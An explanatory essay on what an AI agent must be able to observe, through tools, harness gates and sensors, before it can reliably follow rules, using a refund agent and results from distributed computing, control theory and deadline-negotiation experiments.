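# How tools and sensors change which rules an AI agent can follow

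## Rules, readings and the software around an AI agent

An AI agent consists of a language model, which acts through tools over many steps, and the software that runs it. Companies usually give an agent rules along with its job. For example, a shop may tell the agent that handles its returns to refund an order only if it was delivered in the last 30 days. Delivery within the last 30 days is the rule's condition, the fact that must be true before the rule allows a refund. However capable the model is, the agent can follow the rule reliably only if the model or the software around it can find out whether the condition is true when the agent acts.

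A sensor is anything that reports whether a condition holds, such as a clock, a database lookup, a suite of software tests or a person who answers a question. A reading is what the sensor reports, in the form the agent receives it. A new sensor may let an agent follow a rule whose condition it could previously only guess at. Without a sensor, wording the rule carefully does not help much. People who write rules for agents therefore have to decide which parts of monitoring a rule belong outside the model, and in what form.

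### One tool call from start to finish

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or move money on its own. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, explains that the model produces a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The harness is the software that supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, uses "agent" and "harness" almost interchangeably for this software, while Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Using "agent" for the model and the harness together is more useful, since neither can issue a refund alone.

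Suppose a customer writes to the shop asking for a refund on a lamp, order 4417, because it does not suit the room. Before the model produces any output, the harness assembles a text containing the shop's instructions (including the 30-day rule), the customer's message, and a description of each tool's name, purpose and inputs. According to OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, which lists issuing refunds as an example of what a tool might do, the tool descriptions go into the system message, the part of the text that carries standing instructions. The assembled text is the context, the full set of tokens (words and fragments of words) that the model receives when it produces its next output.

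That output is a request, and the tool has not run yet. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the name of a tool and an input. In the lamp case, the name might be "look up order" and the input 4417. The harness reads the request, runs the lookup in the shop's database, and puts the result in a new message with the same identifier, which links it to the request. Then it sends the model everything again, with the request and the result added. In Codex, as Bolin shows, each new prompt starts with the entire previous prompt, unchanged, and ends with the latest result. The model may then output another request, perhaps for the refund, or a reply to the customer. The loop ends when an output contains no requests.

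The model's only information about the lamp is what came back in that message. It receives the tool's description and the result, but not the code that ran in between. If the database holds a delivery date but the lookup returns only the word "delivered", the model doesn't receive the date. It also has no clock. Microsoft's *Use the functions tool* gives an example in which the model gets the current time by requesting a function, which the developer's code then runs. Training gives a model general knowledge, such as what a refund is and how many days there are in March, but the facts of a particular case reach it only through its context. They usually arrive as text, though OpenAI also lets a tool return images and files.

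A reading can enter the context in two ways. A pushed reading arrives without any request from the model, as when Codex gives the model its working directory at the start. A pulled reading, such as the time in Microsoft's example, arrives only when the agent calls for it, so it depends on the model making the call at the right moment. In Bolin's example, the message that Codex pushes about its surroundings contains the working directory and the type of command shell, but not the time of day. An agent with that message and a time limit would have to pull the time.

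A model can also lose readings it has already received. It can take in only so much text at once, and when a long conversation nears that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compaction keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and discards redundant tool outputs. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes apparent later. A delivery date that the model received early in a case may therefore be missing when the refund comes up. Anthropic adds that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, even before anything is removed. The system in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps a durable log of every event in a session separately from the context, so a fact can be in the log but missing from the context the model is using.

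The harness can act between a request for a tool call and its execution. A program called a gate can examine the proposed call and allow or block it before it runs, and it can use facts that never enter the model's context. OpenAI recommends something similar for the inputs of a call. If the application already has the order number, ordinary code should pass it to the refund tool instead of the model. What an agent "knows" can therefore refer to the model's context or to the records the harness can reach, and the two can differ a good deal.

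### Four things that must go right

Suppose the shop discovers that its agent refunded the lamp 41 days after delivery. At least four different failures could have caused this violation, and the accounts would look the same in each case.

The rule may have been missing from the agent's context, perhaps because the shop changed its policy and nobody updated the instructions, or because compaction dropped the relevant line. The rule may have been there without the agent noticing that it applied, for instance because the customer asked for "a goodwill credit" and the word "refund" never came up. The agent may have recognised a refund but been unable to check the condition because the lookup returned no date. Or the agent may have had the rule, the request and the date in its context, and paid out anyway after the customer pleaded.

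These failures call for different repairs. Rewriting the instructions can restore a missing rule, and clearer wording may help an agent recognise a disguised refund, but neither supplies a missing delivery date. A stronger model may be better at finding the date with the tools it has, or may ask the customer, but it won't help if no tool or person provides the date. Some failures are also easier to identify afterwards. Anyone with a complete log can check whether the rule and the date were in the context, but it is much harder to establish whether the agent overlooked the rule or disregarded it, because the output may be identical.

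*Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2023), which predates the current generation of agents, divides compliance with laws, manners and rules into five steps that any general-purpose agent would have to carry out. The agent internalises the rule by turning an outside text into something it can represent. It identifies the context, meaning the kind of situation it is in and the rules that go with it. It grounds the rule by connecting its terms to particular objects in front of it. It selects an action based on its goals and the grounded rules. Finally, it mitigates any conflicts between rules, or between a rule and the task. Presence, noticing and telling correspond roughly to the first three steps, and acting accordingly covers the last two.

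Instruments affect grounding more directly than any other step, and Wray and colleagues illustrate this with driving. A driver who must obey a speed limit can read the speed off the speedometer. American learners must also stay three seconds behind the car in front, but cars traditionally have no dial for this. The driver has to watch the gap, judge both speeds and keep adjusting just to find out whether he or she is complying. Wray and colleagues note in a footnote that some newer cars have an indicator for following too closely, and that in these cars the rule no longer requires active measurement. The indicator makes this difference without any change in the rule or the driver's skill.

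The paper is a conceptual analysis with a preliminary prototype built in Soar, a long-standing software architecture for modelling cognition. It does not measure how often each step fails. Wray and colleagues had in mind agents that plan with explicit goals. Language models do not work that way internally, but the separation of the steps still applies to them. They also insist that an agent should try to respect a rule even when it cannot observe everything the rule mentions, and that searching for missing information has its own drawbacks and risks, which the agent must weigh when choosing what to do.

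### Following a rule and conforming to it

An agent can conform to a rule without following it. Suppose an agent may refund only orders inside a 30-day window, but it has no delivery dates and approves every request. If 90 of 100 requests are inside the window, its violation rate, the share of its actions that break the rule, is 10%. In a month when every request is inside the window, the rate is zero, even though the rule has no effect on what the agent does.

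An agent that refuses everything never breaks the rule either. It has no meaningful violation rate because it takes no actions, so a violation rate means little without the number of actions. The agent does have 90 cases of over-refusal, in which it declined something the rule allowed. To follow the rule, an agent must use the delivery dates to pay out in the 90 cases and decline in the other 10. One can test this by changing only the delivery date on an order. If the agent's action does not change when the date crosses the 30-day line, the agent was not following the rule, whatever its record. A theorem about knowledge and action states this dependence exactly.

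Philosophers ask much more of rule-following than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) organises the subject around Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, which leads to a sceptical challenge about whether there are any facts about what expressions mean. To judge a refund agent, it is enough to check that the action depends on the condition in the right way, without answering that challenge or deciding whether a language model has intentions.

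Whether an agent follows a rule can depend on whether we count the model alone or the model together with its harness. If a gate in the harness blocks every late refund, the model may keep requesting them without regard to the date, but the shop won't pay them. The model and the harness together then follow the rule against late refunds, though the model alone does not.

### The crew and its instruments

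Distributed cognition is the study of remembering, calculating and checking as work that people and their instruments do together, and it has dealt with the question of whose performance to study since the 1990s. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) give it two principles. The unit of study should include all the parts of a process, even those outside one person's head, and handling objects or passing information between colleagues can count as cognitive. Hutchins took this approach to airline crews in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. He studied the pilots and instruments as one system and asked what psychologists ask about a single mind: how it represents information and what it does with it. This has a practical advantage, since an observer can see a dial or hear a spoken check but can only infer what is in a pilot's memory. Similarly, anyone with an agent's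 log can read its context and tool results, while the processing inside the model is much harder to inspect. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) explicitly connect agents to distributed cognition. They describe the harness as regulating what enters the agent's "perceptual field" and place the agent's intelligence across the model, its stores, its tools and its runtime limits. They interpret how people build agents and don't test whether a given arrangement helps an agent follow rules, but their account suggests looking at the whole arrangement before blaming the model.

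### A refund agent with five rules

The shop's agent can look up orders, write to customers and issue refunds. Its instructions contain five rules:

1. Refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days.
2. Get the customer's confirmation before each refund.
3. Spend at most $2 on tool calls per case.
4. Finish within ten minutes.
5. Do not pressure the customer.

Applying the 30-day rule requires the order's delivery date, today's date and a definition of "delivered". An order may arrive in two parcels a week apart, or a courier may record a delivery that the customer denies receiving. A lookup can retrieve the courier's record, but the shop has to decide whether the rule should rely on it.

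Checking for confirmation requires no lookup, because the customer's own words are already in the context, but each refund needs its own confirmation. If the customer returns a lamp and later in the same conversation a shade, a yes to the first refund does not cover the second, and "yes, it arrived on Tuesday" confirms neither. Whoever applies the rule must know which refund a given yes refers to and that it came before the refund was issued. In a long case, this information must also survive compaction.

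To follow the spending cap, the agent needs to know how much the case has cost so far and how much the next call will cost, because a total that arrives after the call is too late to prevent a breach. The basic exchange provides neither figure, since the agent sends only a tool name and an input and receives only a result. The lookup that fetches the delivery date may also cost money, so checking the rule that depends on that date could use up some of the money allowed under the cap.

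Applying the time limit requires knowing when the case began, what time it is now and roughly how long the remaining steps will take. A delivery date normally stays correct throughout the case, but a reading of elapsed time is out of date by the time the model produces its next message. The rule as written also leaves unclear whether time spent waiting for a customer counts. If it does, the time limit can conflict with the confirmation rule. If the customer has not replied after nine minutes, the agent cannot both complete the refund in time and wait for a yes, so someone must decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

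The rule against pressure is different, because the agent may have every word it has sent in its context and still not know whether those words amount to pressure on this particular customer. People may disagree about it even after reading the whole conversation. Mentioning store credit once is probably not pressure, but mentioning it three times, after two refusals, might be. Wray and colleagues raise the same difficulty with the instruction to "use caution near pedestrians", which depends on what a driver takes "caution" and "near" to mean. A shop might use a proxy, a measurable fact that stands in for a condition nobody can read directly, such as the number of times the agent repeats an offer that the customer has declined. But an agent could keep that number at zero and still put heavy pressure on a customer in a single message.

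## What an agent must know before it can follow a rule

To follow the rule "refund only orders delivered in the last 30 days", whoever releases the money must know, at that moment, that the courier delivered the order no more than 30 days ago. The rule leaves this requirement implicit, so anyone who wants an agent to follow it should write the requirement out, naming the fact, who must know it, and when. A theorem from distributed computing, the study of programs that run on separate machines and coordinate by exchanging messages, shows that every rule of the form "do this only if that is true" carries such a requirement, whether or not its author had knowledge in mind.

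### The Knowledge of Preconditions theorem

The theorem comes from the computer scientist Yoram Moses, who illustrates it with a cash machine in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016). The bank's rule is that the machine may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has a large balance and asks for a modest sum, but the machine's line to the bank is down, so it turns her away. The machine has to refuse her to follow the rule, because without the line it can't distinguish her from someone with an empty account. If it paid Alice, it would also pay that person.

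An agent's local state is the information it can use to decide what to do. For a language model, this is mainly its context. Two situations are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both. An agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that the system could produce and that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. Moses calls an action "conscious", in a sense unrelated to awareness, if the agent's local state completely determines whether the agent performs it.

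Applied to refunds, the proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose the agent pays a refund in some situation without knowing that the order is inside the 30-day window.
2. By the definition of knowledge, the system could also produce a situation that looks the same to the agent and in which the order is outside the window.
3. The local state is the same in both situations and settles whether the agent pays, so the agent pays for the late order too.
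4. The agent therefore breaks the rule in at least one situation that could arise.

An agent that never breaks the rule must know, every time it pays, that the order is inside the window. This requirement holds regardless of how capable the agent is or how its parts communicate, so using a better model does not remove it.

Moses defines knowledge by the information an agent has, so an agent does not need to think or work out what it knows. By this definition, even the switch of a bedside lamp, when off, knows that the lamp is unlit. Similarly, if an agent's context contains a delivery date of 1 March and today's date, 11 April, it knows in Moses's sense that the order is late, even if the model miscounts the days. Moses therefore asks designers both to get the information to the agent and to make sure the agent detects that it has it. The theorem shows that every agent needs the information,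 but it does not guarantee that an agent will use it.

Whether a reading gives knowledge depends on what could have gone wrong. In one of Moses's examples, Alice sends Bob a message, which he receives one step later. If messages always take exactly one step, Alice then knows that Bob has hers. If messages can get lost, she does not know, even when this one arrives. Similarly, a courier's record marked "delivered 12 March" gives the refund agent knowledge only if such records are never wrong.

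*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) examines what a program can learn from a message that does not arrive. Suppose a fraud service contacts the refund agent only about suspicious orders. If the agent hears nothing about the lamp order, either the order is clean or the service has crashed. The agent can conclude that the order is clean only if it can rule out a crash. A designer could add more services that run the same check. If at most two can fail at once, silence from three of them is enough to show that the order is clean.

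### When the model samples its output

The proof assumes that an agent's local state determines what it does, which may not be true of a language model. The model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to a refund one time and a refusal the next. One might hope that this randomness would let an agent without access to delivery dates do better than a deterministic one.

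Randomness cannot help the agent follow the rule if it has no connection with the delivery date. We can count the sampler's random numbers as part of the local state, which then determines the action, so the theorem still applies. Because the random numbers carry no information about the date, they add nothing to what the agent knows about the order. If they did vary with the date, they would amount to a sensor.

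Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, replace knowledge with degrees of belief, which suits sensors that are sometimes wrong. By an agent's belief in a condition they mean the probability of the condition given the agent's local state. This may differ from any confidence that a model expresses in its output. Their main theorem is an equation:

*probability that the condition holds when the agent acts = the agent's average belief in the condition when it acts*

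The equation requires that, within each local state, whether the agent acts is statistically independent of whether the condition is true. Zamir and Moses prove that this independence always holds if the action is deterministic, or if the history up to the moment of acting determines whether the condition is true. A delivery date is part of that history, so the equation applies to a refund agent regardless of how its model samples outputs.

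An agent can follow a rule more reliably by acting only when it is confident that the rule's condition is met. In Zamir and Moses's main example, Alice should fire only if Bob fires at the same time. She sends him two messages, each with a 10% chance of getting lost. Bob fires if at least one arrives, and he sends back a "yes" or a "no", which may also get lost. If Alice always fires, Bob fires with her 99% of the time, although she occasionally fires after receiving a "no". If she holds back whenever a "no" arrives, Bob joins her in 99.899% of the cases where she fires. The improvement depends on using Bob's reply, since holding back at random would leave the figure at 99%.

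The equation also limits how much an agent can guess while following a strict rule. Zamir and Moses show that if the rule's condition holds 99% of the times the agent acts, then in at least 90% of those cases the agent must be at least 90% confident that the condition holds. If the condition is to hold 99.99% of the time, both 90% figures rise to 99%.

### A thousand refund requests

In an example with 1,000 refund requests, the 30-day rule allows 900 and forbids 100. The table compares three agents that have no information about delivery dates with one that has an imperfect sensor.

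| How the agent decides | Refunds paid | Violations | Violation rate | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor, approves everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| No sensor, refuses everything | 0 | 0 | undefined | 900 |
| No sensor, approves half at random | 500 | 50 | 10% | 450 |
| Approves whatever passes a sensor that passes 99% of allowed and 2% of forbidden requests | 893 | 2 | 0.2% | 9 |

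Without a sensor, all the requests look alike, so the agent assigns every order a 90% probability of being inside the window. Zamir and Moses's equation implies that 10% of the refunds it pays will break the rule on average, whether it pays all 1,000 or a random 500. Paying only 500 halves the violations because it halves the refunds, and it also refuses, on average, 450 requests that are inside the window.

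Approving half of refund requests at random never costs the shop less than the better of two simpler policies, approving all of them or refusing all of them, because its cost is the average of theirs. Refusing all requests is better if one wrongful refund costs the shop more than nine wrongful refusals, and approving all of them is better if it costs less.

The sensor passes 891 of the 900 allowed requests and 2 of the 100 forbidden ones. The agent now puts the probability that a request is allowed at about 99.8% if it passes and about 8% if it fails, and it pays only when that probability is high. The violation rate still depends on the mix of requests. If 500 of the 1,000 were late, the same sensor would pass 10 late requests and 495 allowed ones, raising the violation rate from 0.2% to 2%. A rate measured in a quiet month may therefore differ greatly from the rate in the weeks after Christmas.

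### Knowledge outside the model

The theorem applies to whatever one counts as the agent. Suppose a gate in the harness blocks late refunds using a delivery date that the model never receives. If the model and harness together count as the agent, that agent knows the date, because the date is part of their combined local state.

Storing the date in a database helps only if the model or the gate reads it before the refund goes out. Moses's rule of thumb is that the local state should consist of information the agent may use when deciding.

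### Controllable and observable rules

An agent that refuses everyone satisfies the Knowledge of Preconditions theorem trivially, because it never acts. The theorem also doesn't cover events that an agent cannot stop. Supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering that began in the early 1980s, addresses both issues. Its subject is a supervisor, a program that watches a sequence of events and can prevent some of them.

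Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* describes such sequences, with events like a machine breaking down or a factory accepting a part. The simplest models record the order of events but not their times, so the 30-day limit has to appear as its own event. A small version of the refund case needs only three events: the window closes, the customer asks for a refund, and the agent pays. In this version, each event happens at most once, and the agent pays only after a request. The rule forbids paying after the window has closed.

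An event is controllable if the supervisor can prevent it. Payment is controllable, but the closing of the window and the customer's request are not. A rule is controllable if no uncontrollable event can turn a sequence that has obeyed the rule so far into one that breaks it. The rule against late payment is controllable because only a payment can break it. A rule that customers must not ask for refunds after the window closes would not be controllable, because the supervisor cannot stop them from asking.

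*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (Cai, Zhang and Wonham, 2013) defines observability using "lookalike" sequences of events, which differ but appear the same to the supervisor. A rule is observable if, whenever two lookalike sequences have obeyed it so far and the same event could come next after either, the rule allows that event after both or forbids it after both.

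Suppose the supervisor can see requests and payments but not the closing of the window. It sees the same thing, a single request, in each of these sequences:

- The customer asks.
- The window closes, then the customer asks.

The two sequences look the same to the supervisor, but the rule allows payment after the first and forbids it after the second, so the rule is not observable. If we add one sensor, a calendar check that reports when the window closes, the supervisor sees all three events and can tell any two sequences apart. The rule becomes observable, although its wording and what the supervisor can prevent have not changed.

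A supervisor can exactly enforce a specification if and only if the specification is both controllable and observable. "Exactly" means that the supervisor allows everything the specification allows and prevents everything else. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, credit this general result to both Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, and Cieslak, Desclaux and colleagues (1988), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event processes with partial observations*. Without the calendar check, a supervisor could still prevent every late payment by preventing all payments, but it would be enforcing a stricter rule than the shop wrote. Wonham and colleagues note that unobservable specifications generally have no single most permissive substitute, so a designer may have to choose between several stricter rules, none of which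 allows everything the others do.

Later work has kept these limits. Deng, Yang and Qiu (2018), in *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation*, let the supervisor choose at random which events to allow. The probabilities depend only on the sequence of observations, so event sequences that look the same to the supervisor get the same probabilities. Deng and colleagues prove that such supervisors need probabilistic versions of controllability and observability. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, study how to hide a system's secrets from an eavesdropper. Their supervisor also decides only from its observations and cannot prevent uncontrollable events.

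Rule-writers can test each rule by trying to describe a pair of lookalikes, two cases that give the agent the same readings but call for different actions. If such a pair exists, the agent lacks a sensor or has lost a reading. For instance, compaction might reduce a conversation to the words "customer has confirmed", which don't show whether the customer confirmed the lamp or the shade. Failing to find a pair is less conclusive, because the rule-writer may not have thought of the right cases.

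Even an agent with a perfect clock cannot control whether it meets the ten-minute limit, because it cannot make a customer reply in time. The shop can give the agent that control by letting it close the case or transfer the case to a person before the ten minutes are up.

Another difficulty arises when different parts of the system have different information. Say the gate has the delivery date, only the model can interpret the customer's messages, and a refund goes out only if the model requests it and the gate allows it. If the rule requires both an open refund window and the customer's confirmation, the two can work separately. The gate blocks late orders, and the model withholds refunds that the customer has not confirmed. But suppose the shop allows a refund if the window is open *or* the customer reported a fault on the day of delivery. Once the window has closed, the gate cannot reliably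 apply the rule unless the model sends it information about the report. Huang (2005), a master's thesis at Queen's University in Canada, studies systems with several supervisors that each observe part of what happens. A specification can be controllable and observable but fail a further condition, coobservability, in which case the supervisors have to exchange information about events.

### Whether ignorance is an excuse

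Some readers will feel that this asks too much of an agent. They may say that it broke no rule by paying if it had no way to find out that the order was late. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan formalize the intuition behind this objection in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*. In their example, Uma is a doctor whose neighbour, Sam, is ill. She has no obligation to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her about his illness.

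Pacuit and colleagues assign a value to each possible course of events. The value is 2 if Sam stays well and Uma leaves him alone, 1 if she treats him or offers to, whether or not he is ill, and 0 if he is ill and gets no treatment. They call an action good if every best continuation of what has happened so far includes it, and they hold that an agent is obliged to perform an action only if it knows the action is good. Treating Sam is good as soon as he falls ill, but Uma is not obliged to treat him before Ann's visit, because until then she cannot rule out that he is well, in which case offering treatment would only embarrass her.

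On this account, the delivery date determines whether the rule allowed the refund, and what the agent could know determines whether it was at fault. The objection conflates these two judgements. *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, by Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, also distinguishes an objective "ought" from a subjective one. The shop has lost the money whether or not the agent was at fault, so it has good reason to count a late refund as a violation even if it blames nobody.

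Ignorance is also a better excuse for Uma than for the refund agent. Uma does nothing because she doesn't know, but the refund agent pays when it could have declined, asked a question or passed the case on. It takes a risk that the cash machine did not take with Alice. Ignorance is a better excuse when a rule requires action in response to an event, such as "tell the customer if the parcel is delayed". An agent that never learns of the delay has no reason to contact the customer.

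Someone else may be at fault even when the agent has a good excuse. In another of Pacuit and colleagues' examples, a patient has a heart attack in hospital, and the hospital "cannot plead ignorance" because it is obliged to be aware of her condition at all times. The shop is in much the same position, since it decides what its agent can find out. Pacuit and colleagues also describe a nurse who knows that a patient is allergic to the drug Uma is about to inject. Uma has what they call a default obligation to give the drug, which rests on a justified belief and lapses when she learns of the allergy. The nurse is obliged to tell her. Similarly, if the shop's harness has a delivery date that the model lacks, the shop has to arrange for the harness to pass it on or act on it.

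A duty can also go unmet when it is unclear whose it is. Pacuit and colleagues compare a man alone on a beach who sees a boy drowning with the same man among 50 bathers. In the crowd, he no longer has the same reason to think that the duty is his. Something similar can happen in a shop if the person who writes the agent's instructions assumes that a gate checks the dates, while the gate's programmer assumes that the model does. Stating who or what must know the relevant facts for each rule exposes such a gap before it costs the shop money.

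### Sorting rules by the knowledge they need

Rules also differ in the sort of fact they depend on, and each sort creates its own difficulties for a sensor.

| The rule depends on | Example | What someone or something must know at the moment of acting | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present fact | Refund only while the window is open | Whether the window is open now | The fact changes after the reading |
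| A running total | Spend at most $2 per case | The total so far and the cost of the next step | Some entries are missing or late |
| A past event | Refund only after the customer confirms | That the customer confirmed this refund | The agent loses the record |
| A future effect | Do not pressure the customer | How the customer will take the message | No reading exists yet |
| A fact about the agent itself | Hand over the case when unsure | How reliable the agent's own judgement is here | The model has no direct access to the fact |

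Moses calls a fact stable if it remains true once it has become true. "The customer confirmed the lamp refund" describes a past event and is stable, so one reading is enough, provided the agent keeps it. Moses points out that one extra bit of memory can record whether an agent has performed a particular action. A harness could keep a similar bit for each confirmation outside the model's context, where compaction cannot remove it. "The window is open" describes the present and can stop being true, so the agent needs a reading close to the moment of payment. How close depends on how quickly the fact can change. A reading from this morning will usually do for a 30-day window, but perhaps not for the number of lamps in stock.

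If the past event is another agent's action, the agent must know more. Suppose an inspecting agent may approve a returned lamp only if it arrived undamaged, and a paying agent may pay only after that approval. Moses proves that, for actions in a fixed order like this, the paying agent must know that the inspecting agent knew the lamp arrived undamaged. The message "inspection finished" alone would not be enough if inspections can also end in rejection.

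An agent that has added up every charge it has received does not know its total spending if other charges may still arrive. Moses describes a similar problem in a small computer network, where one computer has to print the largest number held by any computer in the network. It holds 75 and learns that its neighbour holds 100, but it cannot print 100 yet because another computer might hold 150. Even after hearing from all four computers in the network, it cannot print the answer if there might be a fifth. But if it knows that no number can exceed 100, the neighbour's message is enough. Similarly, the agent may not need its exact total. If no call costs more than five cents, then after 30 calls the agent knows that it has spent at most $1.50, so it can make another call if its budget is at least $1.55.

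The guarantee that covers delivery dates does not extend to future effects, because the action itself may change whether the condition holds. Zamir and Moses give an extreme case in which an agent chooses at random between two actions, and the condition for the first is that the agent does not perform it. Before choosing, the agent believes the condition has a 50% chance of holding, yet the condition is false every time the agent performs that action. They add that the same problem can arise more naturally when an agent sends a message and the condition concerns what the recipient does later. To follow the rule against pressure, the agent therefore has to predict how the particular message it is about to send will affect the customer, not just estimate how content the customer is now. No sensor can measure that effect beforehand.

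Many facts about a model are not local to it, in Moses's sense that an agent knows a local fact whenever it is true. For example, the model may not know how full its context is or what the last compaction removed. The harness has this information and can supply it as readings. But the rule "hand over the case when unsure" depends on the model's uncertainty, for which the harness has no comparable reading. The model's stated confidence need not match how often it is right, and a shop can check the match only by comparing stated confidence with outcomes over many cases.

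## Testing which limits an agent can already keep track of

Listing what an agent must know to follow a rule does not show whether a particular agent knows it. The agent may get the fact from an unexpected source, such as a timestamp in a log, or it may have the fact in its context and not use it. If the shop's agent keeps running past its ten-minute limit, adding a clock may or may not fix the problem. The shop can find out by running the same task several times, changing one thing about what the agent receives, and comparing what the agent does.

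### Four versions of the same task

To test the ten-minute limit, the shop needs a set of cases that a well-paced agent could finish in time, along with some that it could not finish and should hand to a person. The agent then works through every case in four versions:

1. **No reading.** The instructions state the ten-minute limit once, and nothing reports the time.
2. **Reading.** The harness adds the time left to each message, such as "four minutes left".
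3. **Countable limit.** The instructions replace the ten minutes with something the agent can count in its own context, such as eight messages to the customer.
4. **Reminder.** The harness repeats "the limit is ten minutes" with each message but does not report the time left.

If the agent does better when it can see the time left, the reading has changed its behaviour. The agent can count messages, so the eight-message limit shows whether it can plan around a limit at all. If the agent overruns that limit too, a clock is unlikely to fix the problem. The reminder is included because a countdown both reports the time and keeps bringing up the limit. The reminder also brings up the limit, but its wording is the same with eight minutes left as with one, so it gives the agent no information about the time.

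Even an irrelevant message may affect a model's behavior. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of how models drift from an assigned persona in long coding sessions, includes placebo reminders with unrelated content, such as unit conversions. The placebos raised the models' scores by 0.35 to 0.62 points, and a real reminder of the model's identity and output format added about 0.9 points more. A tester who compares a reminder only with no reminder may therefore overestimate the effect of its wording.

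A quicker check is to ask the agent to review its answer. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents often corrected answers that broke a rule when asked the neutral question "can you double-check that?", and they kept compliant answers 80% to 100% of the time when asked the same question. The question supplies no facts, so a correction suggests that the agent already had the information it needed to comply. Asking it is not a safe remedy for every model, because GLM abandoned some compliant answers when questioned, and its violations persisted.

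### Negotiating against the clock

Time limits are the best-studied case. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) ran all four versions with pairs of agents negotiating a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. The agents had to agree on seven issues, including salary, vacation and starting date, and each had a private table of the points each option was worth. Either agent could accept the latest proposal, make another, or walk away to an alternative worth 4,500 points. If time ran out, there was no deal.

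Each pair of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. To imitate conversation, the simulation deducted the time each message would take to speak at 150 words per minute, and both agents knew this. Neither had a clock. In the control condition, they knew only the total time. In the other condition, each incoming message also began with the time left, such as "137 seconds left".

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, closed 12 of 300 deals without the countdown and 97 of 300 with it. The longest deadline produced the largest gain, from 11 to 56 deals out of 100. The countdown hardly changed the offers or the number of words used in the negotiations. But for offers of equal value under the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times as high with the countdown.

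When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns, the same model closed 98% to 100% of its deals, so it could evidently negotiate and plan around a limit. It also seems to have had enough turns under the time limit, since negotiations without the countdown averaged 6.7 messages. The two kinds of limit are not exactly equivalent, because a long message takes more seconds than a short one but still counts as one turn. An agent with a time limit also has to decide how much to write. For this reason, Sehgal and colleagues treat the comparison as a diagnostic and not as proof of what the agents would have done had they known the time.

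The charge for speaking time does not explain the countdown's benefit. With the charge removed and deadlines made much shorter to keep the task difficult, the countdown raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 1% to 84% with a 30-second deadline, and from 83% to 96% with a 60-second deadline. A second, harder negotiation gave weaker evidence, because agents never reached a deal without the countdown and did so at most 5% of the time with it.

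### Whether the missing countdown was the cause

Sehgal and colleagues' other experiments cast doubt on the obvious explanation, at least in its simple form, that the agents ran out of time because they could not tell how much was left.

In one of them, each message included the words "Deadline approaching" and an instruction to act with urgency, but no number. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this cue than with the countdown, and the difference was statistically significant at 360 seconds and across all deadlines combined. The cue has the same wording with 300 seconds left as with 20, so the agents cannot have learned the time from it. It probably made them settle sooner, which helps in this negotiation whenever a decent offer is available. An agent that hurries on cue may meet the deadline, but it conforms to the limit without following it, and it might hurry just as much when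 it has plenty of time.

Sehgal and colleagues also tested a reminder of the total time, repeated at every turn, and an instruction to track the time. For the latter, they told agents to estimate the number of words exchanged so far, divide by 2.5 to get the seconds elapsed, and subtract the result from the total. The table shows the percentage of deals closed, with each figure based on 300 negotiations. Because results shifted between batches of runs, each row has its own control and countdown figures.

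| Model | Text under test | Control | With the text | With the countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Repeated total | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeated total | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeated total | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction to track time | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Instruction to track time | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Instruction to track time | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

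Repeating the total never did as well as the countdown, so the countdown's benefit does not come only from reminding the model of the deadline. The tracking instruction is harder to reconcile with the simple explanation, because GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with it than with the countdown, even though the instruction gave no reading of the time. The model could make a rough estimate from the messages and speaking rate already in its context. A typical message of 93 words, for example, used up about 37 seconds. The model apparently had much of the information it needed but did not do the calculation until asked.

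GPT-5-mini did worse with the same instruction. The drop in the table is small, but when Sehgal and colleagues removed the charge for speaking time, the model closed 21%, 52% and 60% of its deals at the three deadlines with the instruction, compared with 98%, 98% and 95% without it. A shop that tests the instruction on one model and keeps it after switching to another could make its agent worse.

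Earlier work also suggests that models have some sense of time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that models could judge to some extent how long a dialogue lasted, apparently by relating the number of tokens to the time they would take. Models also shortened their answers when users expressed urgency. Both abilities varied with model size and reasoning.

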